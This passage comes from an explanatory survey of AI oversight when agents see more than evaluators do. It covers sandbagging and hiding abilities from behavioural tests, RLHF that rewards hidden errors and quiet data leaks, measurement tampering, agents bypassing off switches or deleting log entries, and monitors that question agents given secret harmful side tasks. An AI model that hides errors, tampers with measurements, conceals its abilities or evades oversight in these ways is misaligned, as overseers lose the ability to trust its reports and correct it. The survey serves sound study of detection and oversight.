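An action may also be safe now but lead to a position from which no safe action remains. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) addresses this by having the controller check a fixed number of steps ahead. At each step, the controller needs an action that is safe in every state consistent with its history and that leaves it with another such action at the next step.

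Being able to tell two situations apart isn't enough to certify an action. Suppose the counter used for the earlier 50 MB limit on outgoing traffic measures only the main connection, not the backup. With enough readings, the company can distinguish a job that sends 20 MB over the main connection and 10 MB over the backup from one that sends 60 MB and 30 MB. But a measurement of 20 MB on the main connection is consistent with any amount on the backup, so the company can never certify that the total is within the limit.

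Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, prove that this gap is common when measurements miss part of the state. In one example with two quantities, the best design for telling two situations apart measures only one of them, while the best design for certifying an action makes about 63% of its measurements on that quantity and the rest on the other. A large δ between two chosen situations therefore does not show that the overseer has enough information to approve an action.

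### Testing what the agent can perceive

The company may want to test what the agent can see as well as its scripts. For example, after sealing the counter, the company could change the readings and watch whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, the seal has failed. Otherwise, the agent may be unable to see the readings, or may see them and ignore them.

Mahran's result on finer views, mentioned earlier, generalizes this problem. An agent with a finer view than the evaluator's can give the same reply to all inputs that the evaluator can't tell apart. Its behaviour is then at distance 0 from that of an agent with only the evaluator's view, so a test that catches 90% of agents hiding a finer view must also flag at least 90% of agents that don't have one.

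An agent with a coarser view has no such option. It must give the same reply to two inputs it cannot tell apart, so if no reply is acceptable for both, it fails at least one. An evaluator that can tell them apart will discover the failure by trying both. Behaviour can therefore prove that an agent can tell two inputs apart, but it cannot prove the opposite unless the agent cooperates.

Mahran's example uses an "echo test". An evaluator sends the agent a worked solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the evaluator. Each of the 20 possible solutions has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, but the evaluator reads only the final answer.

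| What the agent perceives | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | Passes all 20 cases by always returning valid reasoning with the same answer |
| Answer only | Gives identical replies and passes all 20 cases |
| Answer only, but mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on at least one of these answers |
| Reasoning and answer, but mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails on at least one of these answers |

The evaluator cannot tell the first two agents apart, although one of them can read the reasoning. If it treated failure as a sign of concealment, it would accuse the two agents with a real weakness and clear the one hiding an ability. No other test this evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions an agent can make. For the sealed counter, the company has to rely on how the machines are connected and who has access.

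The result holds only if the agent imitates a weaker system exactly and knows what the evaluator can distinguish. A mistake could reveal that the agent is not that weaker system, but it wouldn't prove concealment unless the evaluator had independent evidence of how honest agents behave, because some honest agent might make the same mistake. Current models imitate imperfectly. In a 2025 experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel, which Mahran discusses, models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor approved 16% to 36% of successful attempts when the models knew about the monitor and 2% to 6% when they did not.

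The theory also assumes that the agent keeps no memory between tests and always gives the same reply to the same input, so it does not cover an agent that writes notes between tests. A coarser agent that randomizes its replies has a small chance of escaping detection. Its chance of passing the echo test on two inputs it cannot distinguish is at most 1 in 4, or about 1 in 1,000 if the evaluator tries each input five times. The evaluator also has to find such a pair, and Mahran does not estimate how many tests that would take.

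Finally, the proof shows that a suitable rule for choosing replies exists, but not that a neural network could learn or compute it. A task might make imitation so difficult that the agent reveals its ability. The theorem therefore implies that passing a behavioural test does not prove a lack of ability, but it does not give the probability of successful concealment.

An evaluator with access to the model's weights can add random noise to them, a test the theorem does not cover. In another experiment that Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues did this to models instructed to underperform. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Mahran expects smaller rises on tasks that require more layers of processing, so a score that stays low under noise does not show that the ability is missing.

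## Training an agent on feedback from people who see less than it does

Many of an agent's habits come from training on people's judgements of its work. If those people see less than the agent does, training can favour behaviour that looks good to them over behaviour that is good, so the information gap can affect the agent's habits before anyone deploys it.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare pairs of runs and say which they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each run, and further training adjusts the agent to get high scores. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball,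 but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave it good marks.

### What the feedback rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this problem mathematically. The agent sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only a view of each run. Let G(*t*) be the true value of trace *t*, and let B(*t′* | *u*) be the probability that the evaluator gives to trace *t′* after seeing view *u*. The apparent value of a run is then the average over the traces the evaluator considers possible:

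G_obs(*t*) = Σ B(*t′* | obs(*t*)) × G(*t′*)

The evaluator prefers one run to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the difference in apparent value and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited data it learns G_obs instead of G, apart from a constant. It then selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average apparent value (J_obs). That policy may not have the highest average true value (J).

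Suppose the company's evaluators value a clean one-batch job at 10 points and a leaking one at −90. They believe, as before, that 2% of jobs leak, so after a high reading they put the chance of a leak at 15.5% and the job's expected value at about −5.5 points. After a low reading, they put its expected value at about 9.8.

The agent now has two more options. It can put off software updates and large queries, which keeps the counter's reading low on a clean job but loses 1 point to delays. It can also use the leaking script, which gains 1 point by saving time, and send the records at quiet moments so that the reading is high only one time in ten. The evaluators notice the delay or the time saved, but they judge the risk of a leak from the counter alone.

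| Job | True value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, run normally | 10 | 8.2 |
| Clean, updates and queries put off | 9 | 8.8 |
| Leaking, sent normally | −89 | −3.0 |
| Leaking, sent at quiet moments | −89 | 9.2 |

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The quiet leak looks best, so training would select it if the agent ever tried it, even if the agent had no plan to deceive anyone.

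The evaluators go wrong because their beliefs stay the same while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues prove that if evaluators knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value. In this example, they would know that every job leaks, so a low reading would not reassure them.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

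E⁺(*t*) = max(0, G_obs(*t*) − G(*t*))

E⁻(*t*) = max(0, G(*t*) − G_obs(*t*))

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures. They define both by comparing the learned policy with a reference policy, in this case the truly best one.

- Deceptive inflation: the learned policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the learned policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value.

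The quiet leak is an example of deceptive inflation. Putting off updates is an example of overjustification, because it reduces the average underestimation error from about 1.8 points to 0.2 but makes the job worth 1 point less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

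Their main theorem concerns a learned policy that looks best but is not truly best, in a case where the truly best policy does not look best. Relative to that best policy, the learned one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof has four steps:

1. For any run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero.
2. Averaging over all of a policy's runs shows that its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ equals J_obs − J.
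3. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger.
4. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher, or its average E⁻ lower. Since its J_obs is higher, a higher E⁺ means deceptive inflation. Since its J is lower, a lower E⁻ means overjustification.

The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that has no separate reward model. It describes what must happen if training goes wrong, but doesn't imply that it will. An overseer also can't identify a bad policy from overestimation alone, because Lang and colleagues show in other examples that the best policy can look better than it is and a poor one can look worse than it is.

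### Hiding errors and writing needless logs

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, plus a penalty *r* if the agent suppressed the error message. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Let *h* be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability it gives to a hidden failure.

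A logged failure looks like a loss of 5 points, while a silent log looks like a loss of *h*(5 + *r*). Hiding errors therefore looks better than logging them when *h* is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% at the table's penalty of *r* = 1.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
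| 50% | Install, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing successfully, the agent should log any errors. It learns to do so from an evaluator with 90% suspicion, but it learns to hide errors from one with 50% suspicion. When the chance is 10%, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. With 50% suspicion it still learns to hide errors, and with 90% suspicion it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. It doesn't learn to stop at any level of suspicion, because stopping always produces a silent log, which the evaluator finds suspicious, whereas hiding errors produces one only when the installation fails.

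In another example, the agent produces needless logs. It installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy is worth 5 points if the installation succeeds and −1 if it fails. By default the log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can turn on detailed logging to show that it succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter and deducts 1 point.

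If the installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, which has a true value of 3. Detailed logging is worth 2.5, and stopping after Python is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values stopping at 5.5, so the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, stopping looks worth 1.5 and detailed logging 2.5, so the agent learns to produce the unwanted logs. The learned policy changes at 30%. The agent never learns the best policy, because stopping produces the same silence as a successful installation, with no risk of a logged failure.

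Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the agents' behaviour always switched at the predicted threshold. In the NumPy example, the theory's predictions were wrong in only four cases.

Evaluators can't always solve the problem by changing which results they prefer. Suppose the best action and a mediocre one usually lead to results that look the same, but the best action occasionally leads to one that looks like the result of a third, worse action. If evaluators prefer the shared appearance, training selects the mediocre action, which produces it every time. If they prefer the other appearance, training selects the third action. A better outcome requires changing the training method or what evaluators can see.

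### Modelling what the evaluator could not see

Lang and colleagues propose fixing this by giving the learning algorithm a description of what the evaluator saw and believed. The algorithm then looks for trace values that, when averaged over those beliefs, would explain the evaluator's choices.

Feedback reveals only one average for each view. If two sets of trace values give the same averages, no amount of feedback can distinguish them. Lang and colleagues write this ambiguity as ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes to the trace values that average to zero in every view (ker B) and could come from adding up rewards for individual states (im Γ). If the only such change is zero, feedback determines the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

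The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator cannot distinguish stopping after Python from a silent success, so the feedback gives only their average, 5.5 points at 90% trust. But the log identifies every other run, and those runs reveal what stopping is worth:

1. Start with a run in which Python installs and NumPy visibly fails, worth 0.
2. Subtract the value of a run in which NumPy visibly fails without Python, −1.
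3. Add the value of doing nothing, 0. The result is 1, the value of stopping after Python.
4. A silent success must then be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6.

The CUDA example does have ambiguity. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so the feedback depends only on the average value of the two cases. The feedback would therefore fit a goal that gives an enormous reward for success with error messages off and a correspondingly low one for success with them on. An agent trained on that goal would hide its errors even though the algorithm had modelled the evaluator correctly.

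Lang and colleagues tested the repair on these two examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four settings, while the repaired version learned the best policy in three. In the fourth, the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, it still hid errors. In the CUDA setting with a 10% chance of success and 90% suspicion, it learned to stop after the drivers even though the theory predicted ambiguity, and the researchers attribute this result to luck. In one of their mathematical examples, a goal that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than standard RLHF does.

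In practice, the algorithm would rarely know the evaluator's beliefs, because they differ from person to person and nobody assigns a probability to every possible run of a long job. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result doesn't cover large errors or cases where ambiguity remains.

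Lang and Forré instead describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "the records stayed inside the company" or "the job finished on time". The evaluator judges how strongly each feature is present and values the run accordingly. The goal can be identified from feedback if the evaluator's beliefs about different views vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can really occur. For example, if evaluators always believe that a job that finished on time also kept the records inside the company, how much they care about each feature cannot be inferred from their choices.

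The algorithm can work without the evaluator's exact features if it uses a broader model that can represent every goal and pattern of feedback the true model allows, and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this. The company may find it easier to pay for full inspections of some jobs, which Lang and colleagues also mention as an alternative.

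### Making the measurements look good

More channels might not be enough if the agent can interfere with them. In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements at once to make a failed task look successful. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might change the tests. If the company added a firewall report to its log and counter, the agent could learn to falsify all three.

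*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early set of tests for methods of detecting measurement tampering. Each of its four datasets has a trusted part, made up of cases simple enough for an overseer to rule out tampering. The untrusted part includes some "fake positives", in which every measurement indicates success but the desired outcome did not occur. A detection method has to rank real successes above fake ones without access to the correct answers for the untrusted cases.

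| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after a program runs | Shine, hardness and printed name | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan really meets a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank and transaction records | Three methods beat the baselines, but none was close to perfect |
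| Text properties | A text meets a particular condition | Three expected changes in an edited version | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Test results | No method clearly beat the baselines |

In one vault program, a robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Another part of the program has already replaced the code that reports shine and name. The measurements of hardness, shine and name then all indicate that the diamond is safe.

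One of the more successful methods used cases in which the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that something has interfered with at least one measurement, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise signs of interference in a model's internal activations, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive.

These experiments used models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers also built the tampering into the data instead of training an agent to tamper. An agent under pressure to avoid detection might leave fewer inconsistent measurements for such a classifier to learn from.

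### Training a model to report what it knows

The announcement of *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* calls detecting such tampering a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the SmartVault illustrates. An obvious approach is to train a reporter by rewarding it for correct answers. A reporter is a model, or part of one, that answers questions such as "Did records leave the company?"

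Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training: a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. If the company trains only on jobs that its auditors judged correctly, both give the same answers. They disagree when a script fools the auditors, which is when the company most needs an honest report.

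Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this problem with causal diagrams. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable. A sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks promising. But they prove two results about what can go wrong:

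- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that always earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. This holds for any method that has no preference among agents that perform equally well in training.

Suppose the company's auditors overlook leaks when the function doing the upload has a name that suggests error reporting. A direct translator loses reward each time it reports one of these leaks, while a simulator loses nothing. Correcting the auditors' marks removes this penalty but doesn't reward the reporter for honesty about leaks the auditors could never have found.

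The second result doesn't mean that eliciting knowledge always fails, because real training methods favour some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. Training might therefore produce a direct translator if reporting the truth is simpler than predicting a person's mistakes, but nobody has shown that it generally is. The reporter's behaviour on cases the evaluator can check won't show whether it is a direct translator, for the same reason that an agent with a finer view can pass as one with a coarser view. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and developers have the same concepts, which may not be true of advanced AI.

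*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to uncover what a model knows but denies knowing. The researchers trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers judged each elicitation method by whether it helped another model, acting as an auditor, guess the secret. They could check every guess because they had planted the secret, but an overseer looking for unknown facts cannot check guesses this way.

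Another approach is to look for signs of cheating inside the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on activations from two versions of a model. One version was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. The impossibility theorem does not apply to such a monitor, because the theorem covers only feedback on behaviour and the monitor has access to activations. But developers still need examples of cheating that they recognise in order to train it.

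Harris and colleagues tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Training also rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label in each prompt stated how generous this reward was. In testing, the label described an evaluator who gave no such reward, a case the model had not seen in training. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. However, in three of the nine training runs, the method did not overcome the model's tendency to agree.

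In their other experiment, a model trained on politically slanted articles gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time when the articles had labels and 49.8% when they did not. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels offset only part of the decline. Neither experiment tested whether a model would reveal facts that its evaluators could not check.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a way to train models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which a judge rewards only for honesty. Admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

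*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training a model to confess might work even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing a test and a cheat has a 50% chance, so the model cheats. If falsely denying the cheat would also fool the judge 50% of the time, the model does better to confess whenever the judge would accept a true confession more than 50% of the time. This is plausible because a cheat is easy to check once the model has pointed it out.

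One experiment used a writing task that specified the number of words in each sentence. A weak judge graded both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count. The judge became worse at detecting wrong answers as training continued, but the accuracy of confessions rose to nearly 100%. The rise might reflect more careful checking as well as greater honesty.

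Confessions would help the company most when the agent could point to lasting evidence, such as the line in a script that uploads records. If the evidence had vanished, the judge would struggle to check whether a confession or denial was true. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer the questions it gets honestly but not confess to problems nobody thought to ask about. They therefore see confessions as a complement to monitoring the chain of thought, where unexpected problems may be easier to spot.

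## Deciding when the agent should report, ask or defer

An agent that has seen evidence that the overseer lacks could report it, ask before acting or leave the decision to the overseer. Whether the overseer can rely on the agent to do so depends on what the agent wants and what each of them knows. Most of the models in this section assume that the agent and the overseer want exactly the same thing, so any failure comes only from the difference in what they know.

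### The off-switch game

In the original off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), an agent can take an action, shut itself down or wait for a human to decide. The agent and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows whether the action is worth taking. The agent loses nothing by waiting, because a rational human will approve the action exactly when it is good. This argument requires the human to know everything the agent knows.

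Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that requirement. Their game has four steps:

1. Chance picks a state of the world, and each party gets its own view of it.
2. The agent disables its off switch and acts, shuts itself down, or waits.
3. If the agent waits, the overseer either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

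In one example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

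If the agent always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than with any other pair of policies. The agent therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though it shares the user's goal and she is perfectly rational.

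If the agent could tell the user which type of code it had, she would run the code only in the two cases where it works. The average payoff would be 2, and the agent could wait every time.

### When more information reduces deference

In this game, better information for either party never lowers the best achievable payoff. But it can make the agent wait less often, as Garber and colleagues show with a second version of the example that has three equally likely system versions and two types of code.

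| Payoff from running the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should wait with both types of code. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the agent should run code A without asking and wait only with code B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two, so the code runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. If the agent still waited with both types, the better-informed user would get only 7/6. Her extra information is most useful when she can also infer from a request which type of code it concerns, and she can do that only if the agent doesn't ask about the other type.

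Giving the agent less information can also make it wait less often. In another example, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a program, which always helps a novice but helps an expert only if there are many bugs. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many, it should go ahead only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it should go ahead in both cases and wait only when there are few.

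An agent with a limited channel for messages can also wait less often than one with no channel. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an agent with three possible observations always waits if it can send no messages, and can always wait if it has three different messages to choose from. With only two messages, the probability that it waits can be arbitrarily small.

Two conditions guarantee that always waiting is among the best policies:

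- The agent's view adds nothing to what the overseer's view reveals about the state.
- The agent can report its whole view to the overseer.

If the agent instead sees everything the overseer sees and more, never waiting for the overseer is among the best policies. This has been the company's situation so far, since the agent sees the log, the counter and the hosts. The company would gain nothing by approving each job if it knew that the agent shared its goals, but it wants approval because it doesn't know that. The company may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a client has just authorised an outside host. Neither then sees everything the other sees, and only full reporting guarantees that waiting does no harm.

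The game has a single round, human feedback carries no penalty, and the agent's and user's goals don't conflict. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice. But the changes in deference also occur with an unsophisticated user, who ignores what a request implies about the agent's view. With such a user, better information can even lower the payoff.

### Making deference a goal in itself

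Another approach is to give the agent a reason to wait that doesn't depend on the payoff from the task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate rewards, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the overseer's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. making only true statements
4. avoiding effects that close off future options
5. doing the task

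The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower-weighted reward can compensate for giving up a higher-weighted one. In a single-round game, the agent's best policy is therefore to wait, whatever either party can see. If training reproduces the rewards imperfectly, the probability of a failure is at most proportional to the errors.

In the first file-deletion game, such an agent would give up the policy worth 1.75. The pair would get 1 if the agent stayed silent and 2 if it reported the type of code. The truthfulness reward penalises false statements but not silence, so only the lowest-priority reward encourages the agent to report it.

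Waiting also doesn't ensure a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements for deference and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes that shutting down is not itself harmful on average and that the overseer is vigilant, meaning she switches the agent off whenever her evidence makes the action look worse than stopping. Vigilance in this sense doesn't require her to look for more evidence.

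People often fail to find the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They tested the code and examined its output, but not in the way that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An agent that waits for approval should therefore also point out what the overseer needs to check.

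### When a helpful agent hides information

An agent can influence the overseer's decision by changing what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies this in games where an agent and a human share a goal that only the human fully knows. An action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effect on the world but give the human a more informative view.

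A helpful agent often has good reason to reveal information. Suppose it is about to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an average value of −0.5, so she should skip it and get 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation has worked, which raises the average to 0.5. The agent's best policy is therefore to turn logging on, but training on partial feedback could teach an agent to hide errors instead.

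Emmons and colleagues also find three situations in which a helpful agent gains by interfering.

An agent may hide information from a user because it has no other way to share what it knows. For example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, some of which won't work with her other software. Only the agent knows which ones, so it deletes them from the list, and she picks a version that works. The agent doesn't need to do this if the user already knows everything it knows, or if it can send her all its information in messages. Relying on messages assumes that reading them takes no effort and that she understands them.

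If the user knows that the agent deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking into account what the user can infer. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the user and agent that avoids this kind of interference, although it may require the user to behave unnaturally.

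**The agent may distort what the user sees to learn her preferences.** A user is choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processors. The agent makes one look as if it were designed for graphics processors and sees which she picks, because it will later have to make that choice for her. This works if she simply picks the one she likes best. The agent has no incentive to do this if she plays optimally, which could mean using her choice as a coded signal. More realistically, the incentive also disappears if they can send each other messages, because she can then state her preference.

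**The user makes mistakes.** Suppose she chooses the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference in value, so she is more likely to choose correctly when the difference is larger. She must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, which she then values at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

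- With the summary, her average payoff is 0.982 × 4 = 3.93.
- With the manual, it is (0.731 × 1 + 0.999 × 7)/2 = 3.86.

A perfectly rational user would get 4 either way. Messages don't remove this incentive, because neither party has any private information to share.

In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had a user choose among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one visible to the user and the other potentially visible to the agent. The agent could hide products from the user. When it saw none of its numbers, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more numbers it saw, the more it gained by hiding products. If the user chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five products, which made the choice for her.

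In these examples the user benefits, but an agent with its own aims could take the same actions. It could delete a line from a list to steer the user towards a version it could exploit, or delete a log entry that revealed a leak. The missing line would look the same whether the agent was helping the user or serving itself. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but an overseer usually doesn't know the policy of a self-interested agent.

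The company can respond by forbidding deletions and letting the agent add notes. If the notes are easy to read, a helpful agent can still say which versions work, so the rule hinders it only slightly, and much less than it hinders an agent that wants to conceal something.

### When the overseer would not check anyway

Asking is useful only if the overseer responds. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when to call on human oversight if it is limited. The agent chooses to *play* (carry out its proposed action) or *ask*, and the overseer chooses to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends this game so that only the agent knows whether its proposal is harmful, and only the overseer knows how much she would mind the possible outcomes.

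| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead, at the cost of asking | The overseer can stop or change the action, at the cost of asking and overseeing |

The agent and the overseer choose at the same time and share the payoff. The overseer can't override a *play*, so her protection depends entirely on the agent's decision to ask.

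In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator on the floor can't see this. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would trust the robot. She would oversee it only if she put the chance above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%. The robot knows that the grab will probably cause an accident, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so it goes ahead.

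The robot is also unsure how much the operator minds accidents. It assigns a 50% chance to her having the payoffs above and a 50% chance to her never wanting to stop the grab. If she responded to requests, asking about a dangerous grab would be worthwhile whenever the chance that she minds exceeded 100/840, or about 12%. The avoidable harm therefore occurs when that chance is above 12% but her own estimate of the danger is 34% or less.

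The problem disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. A request then raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grab, so her earlier estimate no longer matters. Averaged over all proposals, the gain is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

Without this understanding, she could learn from experience. A dangerous grab causes a visible accident 90% of the time and a safe one never does, so one accident is enough to teach her, but by then the harm has happened. The robot could also ask from the start and accept that she will ignore the first request. If she then updates her beliefs, she will oversee from the next round on. Tong shows that if the robot cares enough about future rounds, asking from the start is better than never asking, but does not work out the best policy over many rounds.

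Requests lose their value if the agent makes too many. Suppose the company's agent asks about every leaking job and some clean ones. With the earlier costs, the company should review a job when the probability of a leak is between 5% and 75%, and stop the job when the probability is above 75%.

| Share of clean jobs the agent asks about | Probability of a leak after a request | Best response |
|---|---|---|
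| 0% | 100% | Stop |
| 5% | 29% | Review |
| 20% | 9% | Review |
| 50% | 4% | Let it run |

In Tong's game, the agent shares the overseer's goal, so the fact that it didn't ask can prove that an action is safe. The company can't draw the same conclusion, because an agent that leaked records on purpose wouldn't ask either.

### Monitors that question the agent

The monitor can also start the conversation. In *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor watches an agent work and after each completed action decides whether to ask it a question. The question stays in the agent's context and may affect what it does next. The monitor can't approve, block or undo the agent's actions.

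The main experiment used ten office and administrative tasks and agents running on five models. The researchers secretly gave each agent a harmful side task, such as leaking a password-like key while sending out meeting agendas. Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the monitor. In all the conditions below, the agents expected live oversight.

| Questions the agent received | Side tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
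| Frequent, but generic | 44.4% |
| Selective, about its actions | 29.3% |
| Frequent, about its actions | 20.7% |

Frequent specific questions reduced completion by 25.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 42.7), and two repeats of the experiment gave reductions of 28.0 and 26.3 points. Repeated questioning seems to matter more than the wording of any one question. When the researchers replayed runs up to the first question, further questioning cut completion from 44.0% to 21.3%. A single specific question reduced completion by only 4.7 points more than a generic one, a difference that could be due to chance.

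Monitors weaker than the agent also helped. When GPT-4.1 mini questioned three more capable models, completion fell by 16.7 points. In a separate set of programming tasks, Opus's questions reduced completion by 15.8 points over three repetitions.

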